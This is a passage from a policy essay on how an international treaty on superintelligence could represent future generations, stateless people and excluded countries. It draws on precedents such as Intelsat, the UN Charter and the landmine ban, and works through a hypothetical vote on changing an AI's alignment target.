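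| Enforcing a duty to keep options open | Which choices later people would miss | Some options ought to be closed |

A trustee with a fixed vote would have to take part in decisions that have little to do with the distant future. If she joined the United States and China on a council that made decisions by two votes out of three, she would settle every dispute between them, including those over inspectors' pay, and nobody could vote her out if she settled them badly.

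A power to delay, like the one that might suit a global assembly, requires less knowledge. Suppose the trustee could delay any irreversible act for a year, and the council then had to answer her reasons before going ahead. She would need to judge whether people in 2200 could undo the decision, which engineers can at least investigate, but she would not need to know what those people will enjoy. Limiting the power to irreversible acts would also prevent her from blocking a budget to win concessions, the power that made Israel's commissioner so threatening to politicians.

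Shoham thought his job was to leave future people the widest possible range of choices, and he fought decisions that would severely narrow it. The idea dates back at least to the French constitution of 1793, under which no generation could subject later ones to its laws. The German lawyer Peter Häberle quotes that constitution in another chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*. He contrasts it with "eternity clauses" like the one in Germany's constitution, which protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from any amendment.

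To protect later people, a treaty on superintelligence would need to leave them free in some ways, as the French rule does, and bind them in others, as the German rule does. A clause that forbade anyone ever to set a permanent alignment target would itself be permanent, but it would close one option to keep many others open. The parties should not keep open the option of enslaving people merely because a later generation might want it.

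The safest choice would probably be a trustee who had no vote but could delay irreversible acts to enforce such a duty. She could make governments reconsider without choosing the future for them, but she would be too weak to stop a council that had made up its mind.

### Whose values would a trustee bring?

The Welsh commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Wales, 2026) opens with a message from "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050. She thanks today's adults for their bold decisions and tells them that Wales is "top of the world". The device is harmless, but it illustrates why critics distrust trustees. An official can write whatever she likes for an imaginary child, including approval of the official's own policies.

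The same commissioner has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A person born in 2080 might be grateful for the pause, or might wish Wales had built more data centres and found a cure for her disease sooner. The commissioner may well be right, but he has to rely on his own judgment of what matters.

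No trustee can completely avoid bringing her own values to the job. Even the rule of keeping options open assumes that choice is valuable, and some religious believers would rather pass on what they hold to be true than leave the choice open. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring the trustee to publish her reasons, limiting her to one term, and letting a panel of citizens chosen by lottery question her. The political scientist Graham Smith has argued that offices for future generations need public participation to be legitimate. The panel's members would bring their own values too, but there would be more of them and they would disagree with each other.

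An autocrat could also claim to be the trustee for future people, since he doesn't have to please voters every few years. Santos Campos cites a comparison that classed 75 percent of 60 democracies as long-term in their policies, and 37 percent of 62 autocracies. He warns that these results could change, particularly if China succeeds with its environmental plans. He prefers democracy mainly because a government's legitimacy does not depend on results alone. Forecasting well would not entitle a ruler to choose an AI's values for his people's descendants.

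### What about people who need help now?

Future people could easily outnumber the living, so a trustee who added up lives could win almost any argument. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand would count as saving 100 million lives. That would outweigh a plan certain to save 50 million people now, and food for a refugee camp this month would count for very little. People in the camp could reasonably object to a trustee who reasoned this way, especially if the trustee had a place in the negotiations and they did not.

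So far, offices for future generations have had the opposite problem. The Welsh commissioner's budget is about 50 pence per resident, and Shoham made his best-known threat on behalf of living children. Giving a trustee only the power to delay also limits what present people can lose. Still, roughly 60 million people die each year, and if a safe superintelligence could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But if that year also reduced the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 8.2 million living people. The trustee could then justify the delay without counting future people.

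A trustee would also need a mandate that covers everyone's descendants. Lapid's original bill defined future generations as people who would one day join Israel's population. A trustee appointed by Washington and Beijing might likewise think mainly about future Americans and Chinese. Stateless parents often have stateless children, so a Rohingya woman's great-grandchildren could be as badly represented as she is.

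### The case for ordinary liberal institutions

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to go through a *long reflection* before it makes irreversible choices. This would be a period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good future would be. A treaty that banned superintelligence until a new body had settled that question would be a modest version of the long reflection.

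Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could organise a long reflection without giving up liberal freedoms. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, and society changes with it. A government that wanted two hundred years to prepare for such changes would have to block even modest growth. They add that if the long reflection just means that people keep arguing about values while life goes on, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries.

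A superintelligence could also do this reflecting, perhaps fitting millions of years of human thought into an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if most people rejected its conclusions. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, and if the AI had to persuade them, as anyone else would, it might change very little.

Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt markets, elections, rights and the separation of powers. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can notice when things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Every policy is therefore provisional, which is also the purpose of keeping options open. They are less worried than many about values becoming permanent, because that scenario usually assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No institution has ever had such power, and liberal democracies are designed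 to prevent it.

An experiment published by Oliver Hauser and colleagues in 2014 gives this view some support. Groups of five could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100, and the pool refilled for the next group only if they took no more than half in total. When members decided individually, a greedy minority almost always used up the pool. When they voted and everyone had to take the median amount, the pool consistently lasted. No one represented the later groups, but most members were willing to leave them something once the vote could restrain the rest. Voting worked only when it bound everyone, so a treaty that left out a major AI power might fail as the groups without a vote did.

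Goldstein and Salib offer less to people who are not yet born. They concede that investors today mostly ignore the distant future, and hope that people who expect to live for thousands of years will care about it more. Such people would have good reason to pay for research, and later generations would benefit from the discoveries. But these long-lived people would have no comparable reason to share power with newcomers, and might prefer to keep the best positions for themselves.

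Goldstein and Salib's argument also assumes that advanced AI arrives in societies that are already liberal. Most people live under autocracies, by V-Dem's measure, and no election could remove a council of the United States and China. If that council controlled the only superintelligence, it might become the dominant institution that Goldstein and Salib consider unlikely. Liberals would then have good reason to oppose giving it that control, and a trustee who could delay the decision would be useful to them. Her role would be closer to that of a constitutional court or a second chamber than that of a council of philosophers.

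Their objection to halting growth is much weaker against a ban limited to superintelligence. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year for decades without superintelligence, and people could still trade, vote and argue about values during the ban.

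## Would wider representation prevent a treaty?

If refugees, a citizens' assembly or a trustee could veto the first treaty on superintelligence, there would probably be no treaty, because neither the United States nor China would sign. Weaker powers, such as a right to speak or to receive an answer, have burdened governments much less in past negotiations. Governments can also make the treaty by themselves and promise to share power later, but founders have not always shared it.

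### The case for governments alone

Any pause in AI development may be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the *AI 2040* scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A government that hid the rest might need a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. Arms agreements also collapse, as the American-Russian treaty New START and the Iran nuclear deal did. On this view, a pause would last a decade or two at best, so a treaty that took twenty years to negotiate, as the declaration of Indigenous rights did, would be finished after the danger had arrived.

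Only governments can enforce a treaty's terms. They control the few factories that make advanced chips, and they have inspectors, customs officers and armies, which a thousand people chosen by lottery would not have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties could freeze a violator's assets or, as a last resort, attack a facility that was developing superintelligence.

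The United States and China would find it hard to agree even without wider representation. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that letting Chinese companies catch up would attract Beijing and repel Washington, while preserving the American lead would do the opposite. He adds that China's leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a shared project that weakened the Communist Party. Such leaders would hardly welcome an assembly where Chinese citizens might criticise them before the world.

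Finally, if the talks fail, one government or company may end up in charge, with no rival government to restrain it. A stateless woman would have no vote then either. Suppose talks between governments alone have a 30 percent chance of producing a treaty, and adding an assembly lowers the chance to 25 percent. To justify the risk, the wider treaty would have to improve on having no treaty by at least 1.2 times as much as the narrow one would. Someone who expects extinction without a treaty will think almost any treaty is nearly as good as the best one, and so will refuse even a small drop in the odds.

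This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support leaving out everyone except the two strongest powers. *Introducing Plan A* treats bringing in other countries, as observers with almost no voting power, as "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage because they make the chips or the machines that produce them. Leaving them out could make the deal fail. The case for including Malawi or the Rohingya needs a different argument, because the deal probably wouldn't fail without them.

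### Intelsat's temporary terms

The satellite consortium Intelsat is the best precedent for starting with a small group of countries. Congress committed the United States to a global satellite network in August 1962. Forethought recounts that within a month, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks. They feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that poorer countries would demand one vote per country. Two years later, the United States signed an agreement with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia.

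The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and new members could never reduce its share below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 points from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. But if members disagreed about a budget, contract or launch for sixty days, the United States needed only 8.5 extra points. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that many, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

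The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement required the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, had to let every member of the UN's telecommunications agency join. They capped the American share at 40 percent, took management away from an American company and created an assembly where each country had one vote, although a board with weighted membership handled daily business.

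A narrow start did lead to a wider institution, but conditions were favourable. Everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans would bargain from a stronger position later. Washington also wanted to win over poorer countries and needed governments to allow ground stations on their soil. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. An AI that improved itself could increase the leading country's dominance, and by the date of the promised talks that country might not need anyone's cooperation.

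MacAskill's draft copies the deadline but sets no consequence for missing it. Negotiators could give the leading country the most to lose from delay by requiring the project to stop training more capable models at the deadline unless the members, including those who joined late, have approved permanent terms.

### The UN Charter's lasting privileges

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of the UN Charter in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. When fifty countries met in San Francisco the next spring, only a few details were still open, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar in *Research note on the UN Charter*. Their note is tentative and based on about twenty hours of research. They credit Britain with more of the drafting than MacAskill does, because they say British officials let the Americans take the credit to please the American public.

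The UN Charter's history supports much of the feasibility argument. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and Congress made clear it would not accept the UN without a US veto. The Soviet Union would then need one too. France, which still has its veto eighty years later, got it more by luck. Churchill wanted another European power on the Security Council, and others had to persuade France to take the seat.

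Campaigners attended the San Francisco conference, but the State Department had chosen groups that already agreed with it. They failed to change the veto or the trusteeship of colonies. They secured a human rights commission, which later drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Article 71, which lets non-governmental organisations consult with the Economic and Social Council. The Dalit network that waited fifteen years for accreditation was applying under that article, so even a modest clause can matter decades later, although governments can obstruct its use for years.

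The UN's founders planned to review the Charter in 1955, but the conference never met. An amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments have amended the Charter five times, always to make room for new members after decolonisation. The number of elected seats on the Council rose from six to ten, but the five permanent members kept their vetoes.

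The draft by Scher and colleagues resembles the Charter more than Intelsat in this respect. It requires a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, by consensus. MIRI describes that council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Each review conference could recommend adding India, and either country could block the change every time.

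### A landmine ban without the great powers

In 1996, UN talks that required consensus produced only restrictions on landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Delegates from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and other groups, could speak but not vote at the final negotiations in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, campaigners pressed governments to refuse, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. That December, 122 countries signed it.

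The whole process took fourteen months, less than Intelsat's talks, even though campaigners were in the room. Admitting them evidently doesn't have to slow a negotiation. Persuading governments that want to keep a weapon takes years, and Canada saved that time by going ahead without them.

A treaty on superintelligence couldn't work without the United States and China, because they have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Clearing a minefield in Cambodia makes the children nearby safer whatever Russia does, but if 160 countries stopped training advanced AI and these two carried on, the 160 would be in nearly as much danger as before. A note to the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange.

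The landmine ban grew to more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The stigma against mines may still have influenced some countries outside the treaty. American forces hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, though the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have withdrawn, and that Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty, which the UN and Canada say the text does not allow. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production of mines.

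The ban still does a lot of good. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from a British demining charity, reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025. The treaty also inspired a 2008 ban on cluster munitions (MAG, 2026). But public campaigning could not keep Finland in the treaty once the country feared an armed neighbour that had never joined.

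### A court the great powers rejected

In July 1998, 120 governments voted in Rome to create the International Criminal Court. Seven voted against, including the United States and China, and 21 abstained. More than two hundred non-governmental organisations had taken part in the negotiations. They wanted a prosecutor who could open cases without the Security Council's permission, and a right for victims to be heard. The treaty included both, although judges must approve any case the prosecutor opens independently. The prosecutor's independence was one of the main reasons the United States stayed out. It has since imposed sanctions on the court's officials.

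The court has nonetheless heard from the Rohingya. Myanmar is not a member, but Bangladesh is, and in 2018 the judges decided that the court had jurisdiction over deportations into Bangladesh. Four hundred Rohingya women and girls had sent the judges a submission through their lawyers, many of them signing with a thumbprint. In 2024 the prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the head of Myanmar's army, but the court has no police to arrest him.

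If campaigners had accepted the Security Council's control over cases in return for American membership, China or Russia could have vetoed the Rohingya case. The campaigners gave up the great powers' support and got a court that could hear stateless people. That choice was defensible in Rome, but with superintelligence, a court that heard the Rohingya but had no authority over American and Chinese data centres could do little for them.

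Neither the landmine ban nor the court gradually drew in the countries that had rejected it. Both began with strong terms and many members, and the countries that joined later were similar to those already in. Intelsat began with the most powerful country as a member and shared influence more widely later, because the agreement required new talks and the United States had reasons to hold them. Intelsat's sequence looks more promising for AI, provided that the first agreement sets a date for new talks and a penalty for missing it.

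### Pakistan's warning about gatekeepers

Governments left out of a narrow deal may not wait patiently for the promised talks. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, explained his warning about gatekeeping to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2026. He said that if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold back the rest, existing gaps will widen and a safety policy can turn into "technological exclusion". Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he argued, the decisions could not belong to "a handful of companies or capitals".

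Many governments share the complaint. At the same session, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected that developing countries were receiving standards they had not properly helped to write. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI at the UN this year, up from five delegations four years ago.

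Dar's warning applies to some designs more than others. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would accept the same training limit as Pakistan. Under MacAskill's plan, Pakistan would stop training frontier models while nine other countries built superintelligence. Even an equal limit would favour countries that had already trained larger models, unless the treaty restricted those models too. Pakistan could also face sanctions under rules it had no part in writing.

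An excluded country can still develop and spread a technology that others try to restrict, as Pakistan did. It never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and wealthier countries tried to keep nuclear technology from it. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked. Pakistan built a bomb, and Khan's network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Pakistan wanted the bomb mainly because India was building one, so a larger part in drafting the treaty might not have changed its decision.

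Including Pakistan has also stopped a treaty. The 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva decide by consensus, and since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks there on ending production of material for nuclear weapons. It argues that a halt would lock in India's larger stockpile, much as Dar fears that pacing AI would lock in the leaders' advantage. So Pakistan needs a reason to stay in an AI treaty, such as access to AI services or a vote, but giving every member a veto would repeat the deadlock in Geneva.

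Excluded countries can also join other organisations. Pakistan is one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China launched in July, according to Dawn's *Shifting geopolitics of tech*. That matters less if China signs the treaty. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that a consortium containing the whole chip supply chain would leave fewer outsiders able to threaten it. If so, exclusion makes a treaty fragile only when the people left out can do damage. Stateless people can't do damage such as stealing centrifuge designs, so an argument for including people because of the threat they pose would leave stateless people out.

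### Do people accept a treaty more readily if they had a say?

Excluded people who can't threaten a treaty directly might still affect it through public opinion, since elected governments find it hard to keep unpopular treaties. Political scientists have some evidence on whether inclusion helps.

In a field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, 49 Indonesian villages chose local development projects either at the usual meetings or by a vote of all adults. The projects were broadly similar, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with them and more willing to contribute. In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, students cooperated more under a rule against cheating when their group had voted for it than when a computer imposed the same rule. In both experiments, though, the people whose attitudes changed had taken part themselves, whereas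 almost nobody would sit in a global assembly.

In a survey experiment in four countries, published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found that people judged an international organisation more legitimate when they read that its procedures were good, and also when they read that its results were. Fewer features of procedures and results made a difference for security and climate bodies than for economic ones. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues ran many experiments on how people react to official decisions, and found that people cared far more about getting the result they wanted than about the procedure.

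Governments can also win support without sharing power. The American public had no say in the text of the UN Charter, but in 1945 the State Department ran its first big publicity campaign to promote the UN. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that American support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 to 80 percent within a few months, though the Yalta summit took place during that time and may explain some of the rise.

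There is less evidence on whether agreements last. Desirée Nilsson studied peace agreements signed after the Cold War and found that peace was 64 percent less likely to fail where the agreement gave civil society groups a role. The effect was especially strong in undemocratic countries. However, negotiators may admit such groups mainly where peace is already likely, and the groups in her study lived in the country where the fighting took place.

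Friedman quotes Plan A's estimate that its deal would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. With the hypothetical 30 percent chance of signing, a narrow treaty would have a 15.6 percent chance (0.30 × 0.52) of being signed and lasting that long. A wider treaty with a 25 percent chance of signing would match that if its chance of lasting rose from 52 to about 62 percent, so inclusion would have to cut the risk of collapse or serious impairment by a little over a fifth.

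An effect that large is possible if Nilsson's result applies here even partly. But if representation halved the chance of signing to 15 percent, the wider treaty could not match the narrow one even if it were certain to last. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much each form of representation would deter the great powers from signing, and an advisory assembly would deter them far less than a veto.

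### One proposal under three treaties

Suppose in 2041 a joint project runs an AI that gives equal weight to everyone alive. Companies have begun making digital copies of people, and governments worry that whoever makes the most copies will control the AI's choices. Someone proposes that the AI count only people whom a government has registered. This would exclude the copies, but also many stateless people. Engineers warn that nobody could reliably reverse the change once the AI had adopted it.

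A council of ten states needs seven votes to pass the proposal, and eight states support it. A citizens' assembly votes against it, 610 to 390, but would accept it if an independent registrar could add people whom governments refuse to register. A trustee for future people doesn't mind the register but objects to making any rule permanent, and wants engineers to find a way to undo it first. The assembly thinks that would take too long.

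| Design | What the council must do | If the council ignores the other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Receive their opinions | The change is lawful and takes effect |
| Duty to answer | Publish reasons, wait 90 days and vote again | A court can stop the change until the council answers |
| Consent for irreversible changes | Get both bodies to agree | The change is unlawful, but someone must be able to stop it |

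If the assembly and the trustee can only advise, the council thanks them and passes the change by eight votes to two. Because the two bodies disagree about the remedy, ministers can quote whichever one suits them. From that day, the AI gives a Rohingya woman no weight in its decisions. Newspapers and opposition politicians can use the assembly's report against the governments that voted for the change, but they can no longer undo it.

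A duty to answer requires the council to explain publicly why the AI should ignore people whom governments refuse to register. During the 90 days, two of the proposal's eight supporters, both elected governments, come under pressure at home and switch sides. The second vote is six to four, one short of the seven needed, so the proposal fails. If all eight supporters were autocracies, or if their voters didn't care about refugees, it would pass on day 91. The council might also reply with a single sentence. A court would need the power to reject that reply as an answer, and the engineers would need orders not to install anything without the court's certificate.

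The proposal can't pass as it stands. Adding an independent registrar satisfies the assembly but not the trustee, who still wants a way to undo the change. The council can wait for the engineers, or it can pass a reversible measure with only seven votes, such as ignoring for the next two years any copies made after a certain date. The consent rule would thus push governments toward decisions that later people can correct. The council would be tempted to call every change reversible, so under the treaty, a change to the target should count as irreversible until tests by independent engineers show otherwise.

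Requiring three bodies to agree would stop good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose that each body approves a good change 80 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

| | Good change passes | Bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Council alone | 80% | 30% |
| All three must agree | 51% | 2.7% |
| All three must agree, with three attempts | 88% | 7.9% |

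The consent rule would stop about nine in ten of the bad changes that the council would have passed. It would also stop more than a third of the good ones, but the council could propose those again, whereas nobody could repeal a permanent bad change. The three bodies would hear many of the same experts and might make the same mistakes, so the protection would be weaker in practice. Deadlock would also be dangerous if the existing target proved harmful. The council should therefore always be able to pause the AI or shut it down without asking anyone.

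A court's order or a missing consent will not stop eight governments that control the machines. Under MacAskill's plan, any six of the nine founders could unlock the encrypted model, so giving the trustee a tenth part of the key would not let it stop them. Engineers would have to put a separate lock on changes to the target, which would require both the trustee's and the assembly's keys. Even then, a government with a data centre on its soil might seize the machines and train a new model, but the lock would give other governments time to notice and use their kill switches.

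### Who would sign the strongest version?

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a project could get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. The same reasoning applies to an assembly and a trustee. A great power might tolerate the consent rule in the example because it would leave budgets, inspections and everyday uses of the AI to governments.

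It might even want such a rule as insurance. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg found that politicians writing new constitutions tended to create stronger courts when they were unsure of winning the next elections. Similarly, a government that might be outvoted in 2041 would gain from a rule that stops any future majority from rewriting the AI's target for good. A government certain of winning the race would see the rule only as a restriction on itself. On a council of two that decides by consensus, the United States and China would each already have a veto, so the insurance would be worth less to them than to members of a larger council.

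The best time to ask for a consent rule is therefore while the outcome still looks uncertain, which may be well before the treaty is possible. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, and governments in a crisis will probably use a text that already exists. American officials had drafted the basic structure of the UN by December 1943, sixteen months before the San Francisco conference opened, and most of the countries that attended could change only the details.
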